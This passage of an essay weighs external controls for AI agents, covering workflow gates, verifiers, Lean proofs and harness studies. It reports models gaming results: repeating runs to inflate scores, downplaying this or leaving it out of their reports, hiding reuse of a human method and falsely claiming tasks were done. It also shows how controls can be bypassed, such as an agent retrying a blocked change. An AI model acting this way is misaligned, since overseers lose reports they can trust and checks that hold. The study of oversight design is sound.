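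Kang and colleagues' system turns a company's policy into a graph of steps. After each customer message, a second model identifies how far the case has got and gives the agent the next step. They tested it on the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench with GPT 5.4 in both roles. The chance of completing a task four times out of four rose from 42% to 62% on average. Most of the gain came from telecom, where it rose from 19% to 61%, while retail barely changed. A comparison system that checked only proposed changes to data reached 20% on telecom.

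Putting the same graph in the agent's own prompt did not help with tasks that required a change to the customer's account. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the chance of four successes was 5% both with and without the graph, compared with 68% with the full system. On retail tasks, adding only the graph lowered that chance from 56% to 31%. As with the checklist in the purchasing test, the agent did not always act on the right information when it was in context.

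The system also made agents harder to manipulate. When simulated airline customers invented reasons why they qualified for forbidden changes, they succeeded in 9% of attempts, compared with 20% against an agent without the system. But the system does not guarantee compliance, because a model judges whether each step is complete. The software refuses only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately retries can make the change. The additional model calls cost about 40 cents per conversation.

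## Checking the finished work

Guiding an agent through every step requires extra model calls and rules for each step. Much of that is unnecessary if a verifier can recognise a wrong result once the work is done. With a sound verifier, nobody has to trust the model, and a weaker model just needs more attempts. If 1% of its attempts are right, it will need 100 on average.

How well this works depends on the verifier. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, and f the share of wrong attempts that the verifier lets through. If the verifier accepts all correct work and the harness retries until something passes, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

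(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Attempts that are right | Verifier lets no wrong work through | Lets 1% through | Lets 10% through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 0% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 0% | 50% | 91% |

Retrying a task until a verifier accepts the result is most dangerous on the hardest tasks if the verifier is imperfect, because the model makes more wrong attempts and the verifier might accept any of them. If the verifier is perfect, harder tasks take longer but the accepted result is still right.

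### How Lean checks a proof

Proof checkers come closest to catching every error. Many recent results rely on one called Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and their proofs. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so applying it to a proof of P proves Q. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that the input is a proof of P and rejects it otherwise, much as a compiler rejects code that passes a customer's name to a function expecting an amount. A long proof consists of many such steps, and the kernel checks every one.

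People rarely write these steps out themselves. They use tactics, commands such as "simplify this equation" that find the steps automatically. Tactics are complicated and can have bugs, but the kernel independently checks the steps they produce. A bug in a tactic can therefore make a proof fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one.

Lean also rejects true claims that lack a proper proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman shows an unfinished proof that no fraction squared equals 2. One line is meant to show that the fraction's numerator and denominator have no common factor. This is true of any fraction in lowest terms, but Lean marks the line as an error because the line does not prove the claim.

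When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless a bug in the kernel let a false proof through. Lean's developers had to fix such a bug in 2026. Authors can also add their own axioms, so a model could "prove" a theorem by declaring it an axiom. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, therefore advises running some tests before relying on Lean code written by AI.

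noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release from August 2026 that makes such tests easy to repeat. It lists the axioms behind each main result, and readers can check the proofs again with an independent kernel. They can also run Comparator, a tool that checks whether the code proves exactly the statement in a trusted copy.

With these precautions, it makes no difference who wrote a proof. One project listed on Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, collected 2,349 verified proofs in less than two weeks from eight people and an unknown number of agents, and nobody had to judge whether the contributors were trustworthy.

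Lean does not guarantee that a model will find a proof. If the model fails, the statement may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the model to prove.

### Proofs that nobody had read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an internal model. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

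One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find a solution even slightly better than the standard methods guarantee, so there is almost certainly no fast method for doing this. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Ordinary peer review would have taken a long time to confirm the theorem.

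The same release shows what can happen without a proof checker. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts in the release came with some Lean code, but these three did not.

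In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

Human and machine checking can complement each other. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson recalls that an attempted proof of his conjecture, which he blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong. The AI proof of November 2026 has a Lean certificate, and experts have also worked through and understood it.

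Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof himself. A certificate does not give anyone the understanding that comes from studying a proof, but it is a better authority than most because anyone can run the check again.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

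Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a shop wants to prove that it never refunds more than a customer paid. A programmer defines the remaining balance as the price minus all refunds, and proves that this balance is never negative. If the amounts are natural numbers, the proof is correct but doesn't rule out excess refunds, because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. An order for 200 dollars with 300 dollars of refunds has a balance of zero, so the theorem holds even though the shop has refunded 100 dollars too much.

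Some Lean proofs cover less than the papers they accompany. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Xena's post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. Xena notes that by mid-November nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on this release.

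In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers also claim, among other things, that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean proof does not establish that.

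Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which is much less work than checking the proof. In the August release that noze describes, a reader has to check 12 statements instead of 249 pages. But the release's review status was "agent-reviewed", so even this comparison relied on AI at that point. Careful people make mistakes here too. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a library of mathematical problems stated in Lean, asks contributors to report and fix statements that do not match the original problem.

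### Types, constraints, tests and judges

Few business tasks come with a formal specification, so companies mostly rely on weaker checks.

| Check | What it establishes, if the check itself works | What could slip through at a refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement holds in every case it covers | A rule that does not say what the shop meant |
| Type check | Each value is of the right kind, such as a number for an amount | 410 dollars instead of 140 |
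| Database constraint | Every stored record satisfies the rule, such as one payment per refund | A payment on the wrong customer's order |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | A mistake in a case nobody tested |
| Second model as judge | The judge found no fault | Faults that the judge also misses |

Type checks and database constraints can guarantee only simple properties. For example, a database constraint can block every refund that doesn't refer to an existing order, but it doesn't check whether the agent picked the right order.

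A test suite can check more complicated behaviour, but only for the cases its writers thought of. A program that calculates refunds may pass every test that involves a single refund but get the total wrong when an order has two partial refunds.

Some requirements are hard to turn into tests. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the study shows that agents can produce working code without producing good research.

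*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI by the same standards as human work on tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason high scores can overstate how useful a model is at work.

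A second model can judge things that are hard to test, such as whether a message to a customer promises anything untrue. But it can also be wrong, and because models often make the same mistakes, it may miss the same faults the agent missed. It also cannot verify the agent's account of its work from that account alone, so it should at least be given records of what the agent did.

### An agent's report on its own work

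An agent's own report is not an independent check, because the same model that made any mistakes also describes the result. A report can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and counting only the part of the method that followed the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

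Both models reported better results than this. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left its own out.

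The reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail but barely mentioned that they were based on existing work and had little effect. Owen and Bye say these descriptions were not directly untrue, so checking them sentence by sentence might have found nothing wrong. If someone else had repeated the training a fixed number of times, they would probably have found that the scores were inflated.

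Newer models had the same problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which its training data probably included, but it did not mention this in its report. The researchers had to check every submission carefully, which reduced the benefit of using AI for the research.

### Making "done" depend on a check

A harness can wait to mark a task as done until a program has confirmed the result. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) tested a system that does this for unsupervised agents. A model first turns the goal into a state machine in which every state has a check, such as a command that runs certain tests. The software moves to the next state only after the check has run and passed. If the agent cannot pass a check within a set number of attempts, the software stops and records the failure.

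Deng proves that a task marked as done has really met its goal if three assumptions hold:

- A check never passes when its condition is false.
- The software never marks a task as done unless the checks have run and passed.
- The conditions, taken together, are enough to establish the goal.

If the software marks a task as done, every check must have passed, so every condition holds. Together, the conditions establish the goal. Developers can examine the code to see whether the second assumption holds, but the third is harder to ensure because a model chooses the checks.

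In an early test, one goal required a file called "hello.py", but the model wrote checks for "hellopy.py". Another goal required a program to reject five kinds of unsafe file path, but the model checked only that the program raised an error, and the agent passed that check with one line of code. The checks worked as written, but the specifications were wrong, like those in mathematics.

The main experiment used 20 small programming tasks with traps and 50 repairs to real software from the SWE-bench Lite set. Deng compared Autopilot with Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its own attempts and tries again, and with StateFlow, whose state machine can report success without a check. Three models attempted each task five times with each system, for a total of 3,150 runs of up to ten minutes each. Separate tests, hidden from the agents, determined whether the work was correct.

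| System | Right, reported as done | Wrong, reported as done | Right, not reported as done | Neither right nor reported as done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 32 | 928 |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 199 | 674 |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 6 | 488 |

(Deng gives 85 for the first figure, but only 80 fits the number of runs and the reported success rates.)

Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of its runs, compared with 8.10% for Reflexion and 25.05% for StateFlow. On the repairs to real software, it did so five times in 750 runs, while StateFlow did so 253 times.

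Much of this difference came from runs that Autopilot stopped before the agent had done anything. An audit first checked whether the plan covered the goal, using a short script and sometimes a second model as judge, and it rejected the plan in 866 runs. StateFlow had no such audit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of requiring checks before success, contrary to Deng's claim.

Someone who receives a report of success needs to know how often such reports are wrong. Of Autopilot's 90 reports of success, 10 (11%) were wrong, compared with nearly half for the other two systems. However, Autopilot did not complete any repairs to real software, so all five of its reports of success on those tasks were false.

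The audit also missed the flawed plans behind the ten false reports, and in an earlier trial it blocked seven of 35 runs that would have produced correct work. Deng's figures do not separate the judge's errors from the script's.

All ten false reports came from the strongest of the three models. According to Deng, this is because the weaker ones could not write code plausible enough to pass. If so, a check that works for one model may need to be stricter for a more capable one, whose wrong work looks more convincing. The measurement software needs checking too. In Deng's first run, Reflexion and StateFlow appeared to report false successes every time, but a rejected setting had kept the model from producing any output.

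### When the check comes too late

A failed attempt at a proof does no harm because nobody has acted on it. Failed attempts by an agent that handles refunds are also harmless only if nothing the agent prepares takes effect before it passes the check.

Some actions must happen before the work is finished. For example, an agent that needs more information from a customer has to send its question while the case is still open. If that message also promises a full refund, the customer will read the promise before any final check. No compensating action can unsend the message, so a gate has to check it before the agent sends it.

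Checking only the result also fails when the way an agent reached it matters. METR found this when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and flagged the model's behaviour in some runs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

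An agent handling refunds might tell a caller the address on an account and only afterwards confirm who is calling. A final check that looks only at the finished case will find a confirmed identity, a valid order and a correct payment. To detect the mistake, the check would also need a log showing the order of the steps, kept by software so that the agent cannot change it. Even then, if the caller turns out to be someone else, the shop has already given a customer's address to a stranger.

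## The argument that better models make hand-built control unnecessary

The refund desk now has a state machine, a gate, payment keys, a protected log and a final check. Developers have to write and maintain this software, and all of it reflects how they expected a refund to go. Critics of hand-built control argue that such structure helps weak models but becomes unnecessary, or even harmful, as models improve.

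### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a general method that can use far more computing power eventually overtakes the program. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. According to Sutton, the two methods that keep improving with more computing power are search and learning.

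For agents, the written workflow is the built-in knowledge and the model's training is the general method. A workflow can handle only the cases its developer foresaw. For example, a refund should go back to the original card, but the customer may have closed that account. If the developer did not think of this, the workflow has no next step, while a capable agent could find out how the shop handles such cases.

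Rules written for a weak model can also hold back a strong one. For example, a fixed sequence of small steps that keeps a weak model on task also prevents a strong model from using a better approach. *Harness-Zero* (2026) similarly argues that the code of a harness contains assumptions about how a model should act, and that these go out of date as models change.

Updating the code also takes a lot of work. Liu and Han (2026) note in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that popular harnesses for coding agents have more than two releases a day. They cite a test of 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model, in which scores did not improve significantly but token use nearly doubled.

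Finally, models may be able to supply the structure themselves. They can learn procedures in training and write programs for exact calculations. In *Harness-Zero*, a second copy of the same model guides the agent in place of hand-written code. This averaged 81.1% over six settings, compared with 78.1% for a coded harness and 68.6% for a minimal one. Because the agent did much better with guidance than without it, the result is better evidence for replacing code with a model than for removing structure.

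### Thin and thick harnesses

Researchers can test the argument by running the same model in a thin harness and a thick one. A common thin harness is mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. The same team had earlier built SWE-agent, which gave models special commands for viewing and editing files. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that mini-SWE-agent scores 74% or more on SWE-bench Verified with a leading model.

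Figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, suggest that the harness matters less for stronger models. Scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while scores with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range covers fewer harnesses and mixes two models, so the comparison is rough.

Most such comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once, although ten runs of the same setup can differ by up to six percentage points. Liu and Han therefore repeated runs to see how much of the difference was chance. They tested seven models in mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of these tasks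 in every run. Across four models and a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average.

The gap between harnesses was larger for some models. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses, and many of the model's replies hit the output limit and were cut off. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. The weakest of the seven models did best in the thin harness, so the results do not show that weak models need a thick one either.

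Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found that a simple harness did better than more elaborate ones in machine learning competitions. They gave agents 24 hours for each of 30 past competitions. Their own system, Malena, is a single agent with a command line and a few simple tools. Four rival systems added structure such as search trees or teams of agents. With the same model, GLM 5.2, and the same hardware, Malena won medals in 62.5% of competitions, while the best rival won them in 47.1%. Extra structure did not help Malena. On a set of 14 competitions, a single copy had a medal rate of 55.7%, compared with 33.3% for three copies that worked in parallel and exchanged messages.

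Brilliantov and colleagues may have tuned their own system more carefully, although they also fixed bugs in the others. Malena sends its whole growing history on every turn, so its model use cost about 12 dollars per run, compared with 2 dollars for one rival. With the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the structured systems came out slightly ahead, but within the margin of error. The researchers hypothesize that models have already learned what the harness used to provide, because developers now train them to plan, run code and fix errors over many turns.

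*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the benefit of a harness does not always shrink as models improve. It compared a thin harness, mini-SWE-agent, with a thicker one, OpenCode, using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. In repairing faults in existing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, but a change of that size could be chance, given how much repeated runs vary. On a harder task, writing a whole program that behaves like an existing one, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 with OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.5. All the models ran with thinking switched off, which may have made them more dependent on the harness.

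Hu and colleagues also added components to the thin harness one at a time. Specialised helpers that studied the original program or compared its behaviour with the new one raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points. General helpers for jobs such as design and testing lowered the score, and shortening the agent's history lowered it by 4.9 points. The thickness of a harness is therefore a poor measure of whether it will help, because the benefit depends on what the added components do.

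### Plans, notes and reminders

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effects of two common aids: a written plan that the agent updates and sees on every turn, and a set of special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Both aids | No plan | Command line instead of special tools |
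|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The plan nearly doubled the success rate of the smallest model, which otherwise often stopped before editing anything. It did not improve the other models' results, but it cut the cost of running the two strongest by about 30%, mainly because they checked less after making a change. The special tools helped the smallest model and slightly hindered the largest. Mistral was an exception to this pattern, as it matched the largest Nemotron model but lost 23 points without the tools. Even a strong model may depend on a particular aid because of how its developers trained it.

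*Beyond pass@1* tested whether agents do better on long tasks when they can keep notes. In about half of the study's 23,392 runs, the agent could save notes to a notepad, and the harness inserted all of them into the prompt on every turn. On tasks that take people over half an hour, the notepad did not raise any model's score for completed parts of the task. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral 24B's fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The study classifies six models as harmed and four as unaffected, though it treats a drop of 0.03 as harm for one model and as no effect for another.

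The losses did not grow steadily with the strength of the model, as the bitter lesson might suggest they would. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the strongest, barely changed. The notes also used up steps and tokens, both of which the study limited. Other forms of memory can help. *Harness Engineering* cites an experiment in which long-term memory added 5.6 points on a coding test. But a notepad that the model fills in is not external state control, because nothing checks the notes against the environment and they do not prevent any action. The study recommends dividing long tasks into parts and restarting from verified checkpoints, which requires software or people to do the verifying.

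Planning did not help a leading model control a robot arm either. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 simulated tasks, with three attempts at each. The model succeeded in 65.0% of attempts when it started immediately and in 61.7% when it first had to divide the task into parts, a difference of two attempts out of 60. Attempts with planning also took longer. Adding 12 written reminders based on earlier failures gave a success rate of 60.0%. These differences are too small to show that planning or the reminders did harm, but there is no sign that either helped.

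GPT-6 Astra did not need advice on how to approach the task, but it still benefited from other parts of the robot's harness, including those that gave it better information and exact calculation. Sharper camera images raised success from 65.0% to 83.3%. In a later version, having the model correct the movements proposed by a specialised robot model raised success from 90.0% to 96.7%. Success fell from 43.3% to 20.0% when the model had to calculate the angle of each joint itself, without standard software for converting positions into angles. The finished harness scored 83.3% on a larger test, while another harness using the same model scored 57.1%.

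### Missing skill and limited authority

Supporters of external control can accept most of this evidence. They distinguish plans and reminders, which make up for missing skill and should become less useful as models improve, from payment limits, which restrict authority. Companies impose such limits on skilled people too, for example by requiring a second signature on a trusted bookkeeper's payments. Sutton's essay discusses how to make programs more capable but doesn't address what a capable program should be allowed to do.

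The studies of harnesses mostly do not address this second question. Fan and colleagues kept the same permission system in every run, including the ones without a plan or special tools. Hu and colleagues treated permissions separately, as external constraints. A coding test would not show the value of permissions, because it measures whether the software works, not whether the agent exceeded its permissions.

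Liu and Han needed this kind of restriction in their own experiment. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked access at the network level. Looking up an existing repair is a sensible way to fix software, and a more skilled agent would probably find one more easily. But the researchers wanted to measure something else, so they would have needed the block even with better models.

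The refund desk has controls of both types, and one that fits neither.

| Control | Why the shop needs it | What happens as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that explains how to handle each step | The agent may not know how | The shop can try removing it |
| A list of finished steps | The agent may lose track | The shop can try removing it |
| Approval above 100 dollars | The decision belongs to the manager | It stays, though the shop may raise the limit |
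| Payment credentials that the agent cannot read | The agent must not pay outside the process | It stays |
| A unique key for each payment | Nobody can tell whether a delayed request will still arrive | It stays |

The payment key makes up for missing information, which no amount of skill can replace. For the customer with the closed card account, a capable agent may be much better than a workflow at working out that the shop should pay by bank transfer. But a thief who had taken over the customer's account would also ask for the money to go to a new bank account. The shop can let the agent find the solution but give only a person the authority to approve the new account.

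The same reasoning limits what models can gain by writing their own controls. A model can draft a state machine or a set of rules, and may do it better than a programmer, but the rules no longer restrict the agent if it can change them while it works.

Critics can point out that newer models also respect limits more often, as the 840 office runs without a forbidden action suggest. If an agent never tries to pay without approval, a gate that blocks such payments does nothing. But the shop would have to establish that the agent never tries this for each new version of the model, whereas the gate works with any version. The gate is also simple, because it only has to look up an approval and compare two amounts.

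### Where the distinction blurs

The checklist rule "confirm the caller's identity before discussing the account" reminds an agent that might forget, but it also protects the customer, who has a right to privacy however skilled the agent is. A company that removed the checklist because its new model no longer forgets steps could remove a rule it meant to keep. It would be safer to build the rule into the software that releases account details and then drop the reminder.

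Fan and colleagues' harness has a similar rule, which prevents the agent from editing a file it has not read. The harness also checks whether the file has changed since the agent read it. A strong model might seem careful enough to do without the rule, but the check would still protect other people's work, because the agent cannot know about their changes unless it looks again.

Approval limits can also have two purposes. The shop may require approval above 100 dollars because the manager is accountable for the money, or because it expects the manager to judge difficult cases better than the agent. If the agent's judgement became better than the manager's, only the first reason would remain. Employers give experienced staff higher limits for much the same reason, so a limit on authority need not stay fixed.

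Some aids may be worth keeping even for experts. Pilots use checklists throughout their careers because experienced people still make slips. Strong models make a similar mistake when they declare a task finished too early. In the three-hour technical tests by Li and colleagues, the harness checked each claim of completion and sent the agent back to work if the check failed. In total, 92% of these claims came in runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, but it typically made its first claim after seven minutes and averaged 24 claims per unsolved run. Knowing when work is finished is a skill, so this problem should fade as models improve, but even the model that solved the most tasks still has it.

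### What would count against each side

The critics' case would be weaker if thick harnesses kept their advantage as models improved. Hu and colleagues' results already suggest this for writing whole programs. A better test would use newer models with thinking switched on and run every combination of model and harness several times. If the advantage held or grew over several generations of models, the bitter lesson would be a poor guide to that kind of work. The critics' case would also be weaker if a more capable generation broke limits on its authority more often than the one before it.

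A shop could test whether it still needs a gate by running the same varied cases with and without one, using a simulated payment system. It would count the forbidden payments made and the valid refunds the gate refused. If agents without the gate made no forbidden payments in enough cases to support the failure rate the shop needs, and the same happened with each new model, the gate would be preventing nothing, and every valid refund it refused would be a loss. One automatically compiled version of the airline rules, for example, blocked ten of 49 correct changes. The shop could correct the rules, but if the errors returned with every change of policy, removing the gate might be better.

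The case for payment keys does not depend on these experiments. It would be much weaker only if networks and payment providers could guarantee a maximum delay.

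## When external control is needed

A shop that has to choose its controls now can't wait several generations to see how models turn out. It can decide by asking five questions about each action it wants to give an agent:

1. What failure rate is tolerable?
2. Can anyone undo the harm?
3. Can software recognise the failure from the task state?
4. Is there a specification worth enforcing?
5. Would someone notice an error in time?

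The need for external control can differ between steps of the same task. When a shop issues a refund, it may never recover money sent to the wrong person, but a clumsy sentence in the message explaining the refund does very little harm.

The tolerable failure rate depends largely on whether a person sees the agent's output before it takes effect. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US government standards centre, calls work that a person reviews first "augmentation" and work where the agent's output is the final action "automation". An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable on its own. The researchers expect that autonomous work in critical infrastructure or public safety will need success rates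 of 99.9% to 99.999%. In March 2026, having tested models released up to late 2025, they thought no agent came close. Newer models do better, but establishing a 99.9% success rate takes about 3,000 clean runs, and even GPT-5.6 has only 840 on office tasks.

People can undo harm only if they notice it in time. If a shop checks its accounts once a month and its bank can recall a transfer only within a few days, most wrong payments are irreversible in practice. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion lets people reverse a mistake only if they notice it within that time.

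Software can correctly detect that an action breaks a rule and still be wrong to block it, if the rule is bad. A shop can test a proposed refund rule on last year's cases before enforcing it. If the rule would have blocked a refund that staff handled correctly, the shop needs to change the rule.

An agent needs no special control if its errors do little damage and are easy to notice and reverse. If the task state reveals the failure, a gate with a sound rule can block the action. A verifier can catch failures that show only in the finished work, provided that nothing takes effect before the check. If software can't recognise the failure at all, either a person has to approve the action or the agent shouldn't have the authority to take it.

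### What a gate costs and saves

For failures that cost money, a shop can compare what a gate saves with what it costs. Let

- e be the share of runs in which the agent would break the rule,
- c the share of those violations that the gate catches,
- L the average loss from a violation,
- f the share of runs in which the gate refuses a valid action,
- B the cost of such a refusal, and
- M the cost of building and maintaining the gate, per run.

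Without the gate, violations cost an average of e·L per run. With it, the shop still loses e·(1 − c)·L to the violations that the gate misses, and also pays f·B + M. The gate is therefore worth having when

e·c·L > f·B + M

Suppose a refund agent would break a rule in 0.2% of runs, each violation costs the shop 400 dollars, and a gate catches 90% of violations. The gate then saves 0.002 × 0.9 × 400 = 0.72 dollars per refund. Suppose it also wrongly blocks 1% of refunds, each wrongly blocked refund takes 5 dollars of staff time to sort out, and upkeep costs 5 cents per refund. The gate then costs 0.01 × 5 + 0.05 = 0.10 dollars per refund. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop's net saving is 620 dollars a day.

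These figures are invented, but they show which changes would reverse the decision.

| Change | Saving per refund | Cost per refund | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 cents | 10 cents | Yes |
| A better model breaks the rule in only 0.02% of runs | 7 cents | 10 cents | No |
| The same better model, but a violation costs 4,000 dollars | 72 cents | 10 cents | Yes |
| The gate wrongly blocks 20% of refunds | 72 cents | 1.05 dollars | No |
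| The shop has 20 refunds a day, with the same total upkeep | 72 cents | 2.55 dollars | No |

A better model can weaken the case for hand-built control. With the other figures unchanged, the gate no longer pays for itself once the agent breaks the rule less than about once in 3,600 runs. But the shop would need about 10,800 runs without a violation to show that the agent has reached this level. The Princeton University researchers also recommend repeating such tests regularly, because providers update their models often and newer ones are not always more reliable.

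A false-block rate of 20% is realistic for a badly made gate, as one compiled version of the airline rules showed. Small shops spread a gate's upkeep over few refunds, so they may do better to buy a payment service with built-in limits than to write their own.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement helps when failures are frequent and state-decidable, and does harm when the gate's decisions are wrong. In the formula, e and c are high in the first case, and f is high in the second. However, their tests counted every failure equally, so their conclusion leaves out L. A gate against a rare violation can still be worth having if the violation is serious enough.

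The violation rate is also hard to measure because it depends on who uses the agent. If 1% of a shop's customers invented excuses and succeeded 20% of the time, as the simulated airline customers did with an unguided agent, they alone would cause violations in 0.2% of runs. The rate would probably then rise, since people who find a trick that works tend to repeat it and tell others.

### When average cost is the wrong measure

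An average is a good guide for a shop that can cover occasional losses from its other refunds, but not for one that a single loss could bankrupt. A company that takes a 0.1% risk of bankruptcy in every run has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 runs, however profitable the average run is.

Averages also don't show who is harmed. A patient who receives the wrong dose does not share in the money the hospital saved by using an agent, and no payment can reverse a death. Estimates of expected loss are also unreliable for rare disasters. If the chance of a disaster is between one in 10,000 and one in a million, the expected loss is uncertain by a factor of 100.

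Where lives or irreversible losses are at stake, people therefore set a ceiling on the failure rate first, and compare costs only among the designs that stay below it. If r is the highest acceptable rate, the condition for a gate becomes

e·(1 − c) ≤ r

Suppose the ceiling is one failure in 100,000 runs and the agent would again break the rule in 0.2% of them. The gate must then catch at least 99.5% of violations. A gate that catches 90% easily passes the cost test, but it lets through one violation in 5,000 runs, which is 20 times the ceiling. A second gate that also catches 90% would reduce this to one in 50,000 if the two gates fail independently. It would add little if both gates read the same faulty database.

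A ceiling stops a company from giving up safety whenever the calculation for a particular case favours it. Someone still has to weigh the trade-offs when setting the ceiling, since a ceiling of zero would keep every aircraft on the ground.

When the permitted failure rate is very low, testing also cannot be the main source of evidence. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers have to rely on the design instead. According to the Princeton University researchers, the aviation software standard DO-178C requires deterministic behaviour as well as extensive testing, and IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control, sets stricter failure targets and development rules where failures would be more dangerous. Software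 that responds differently to the same input on different runs does not easily fit such standards. An agent could still draft a maintenance plan, because an engineer can check it before work on the aircraft begins.

### Four kinds of work

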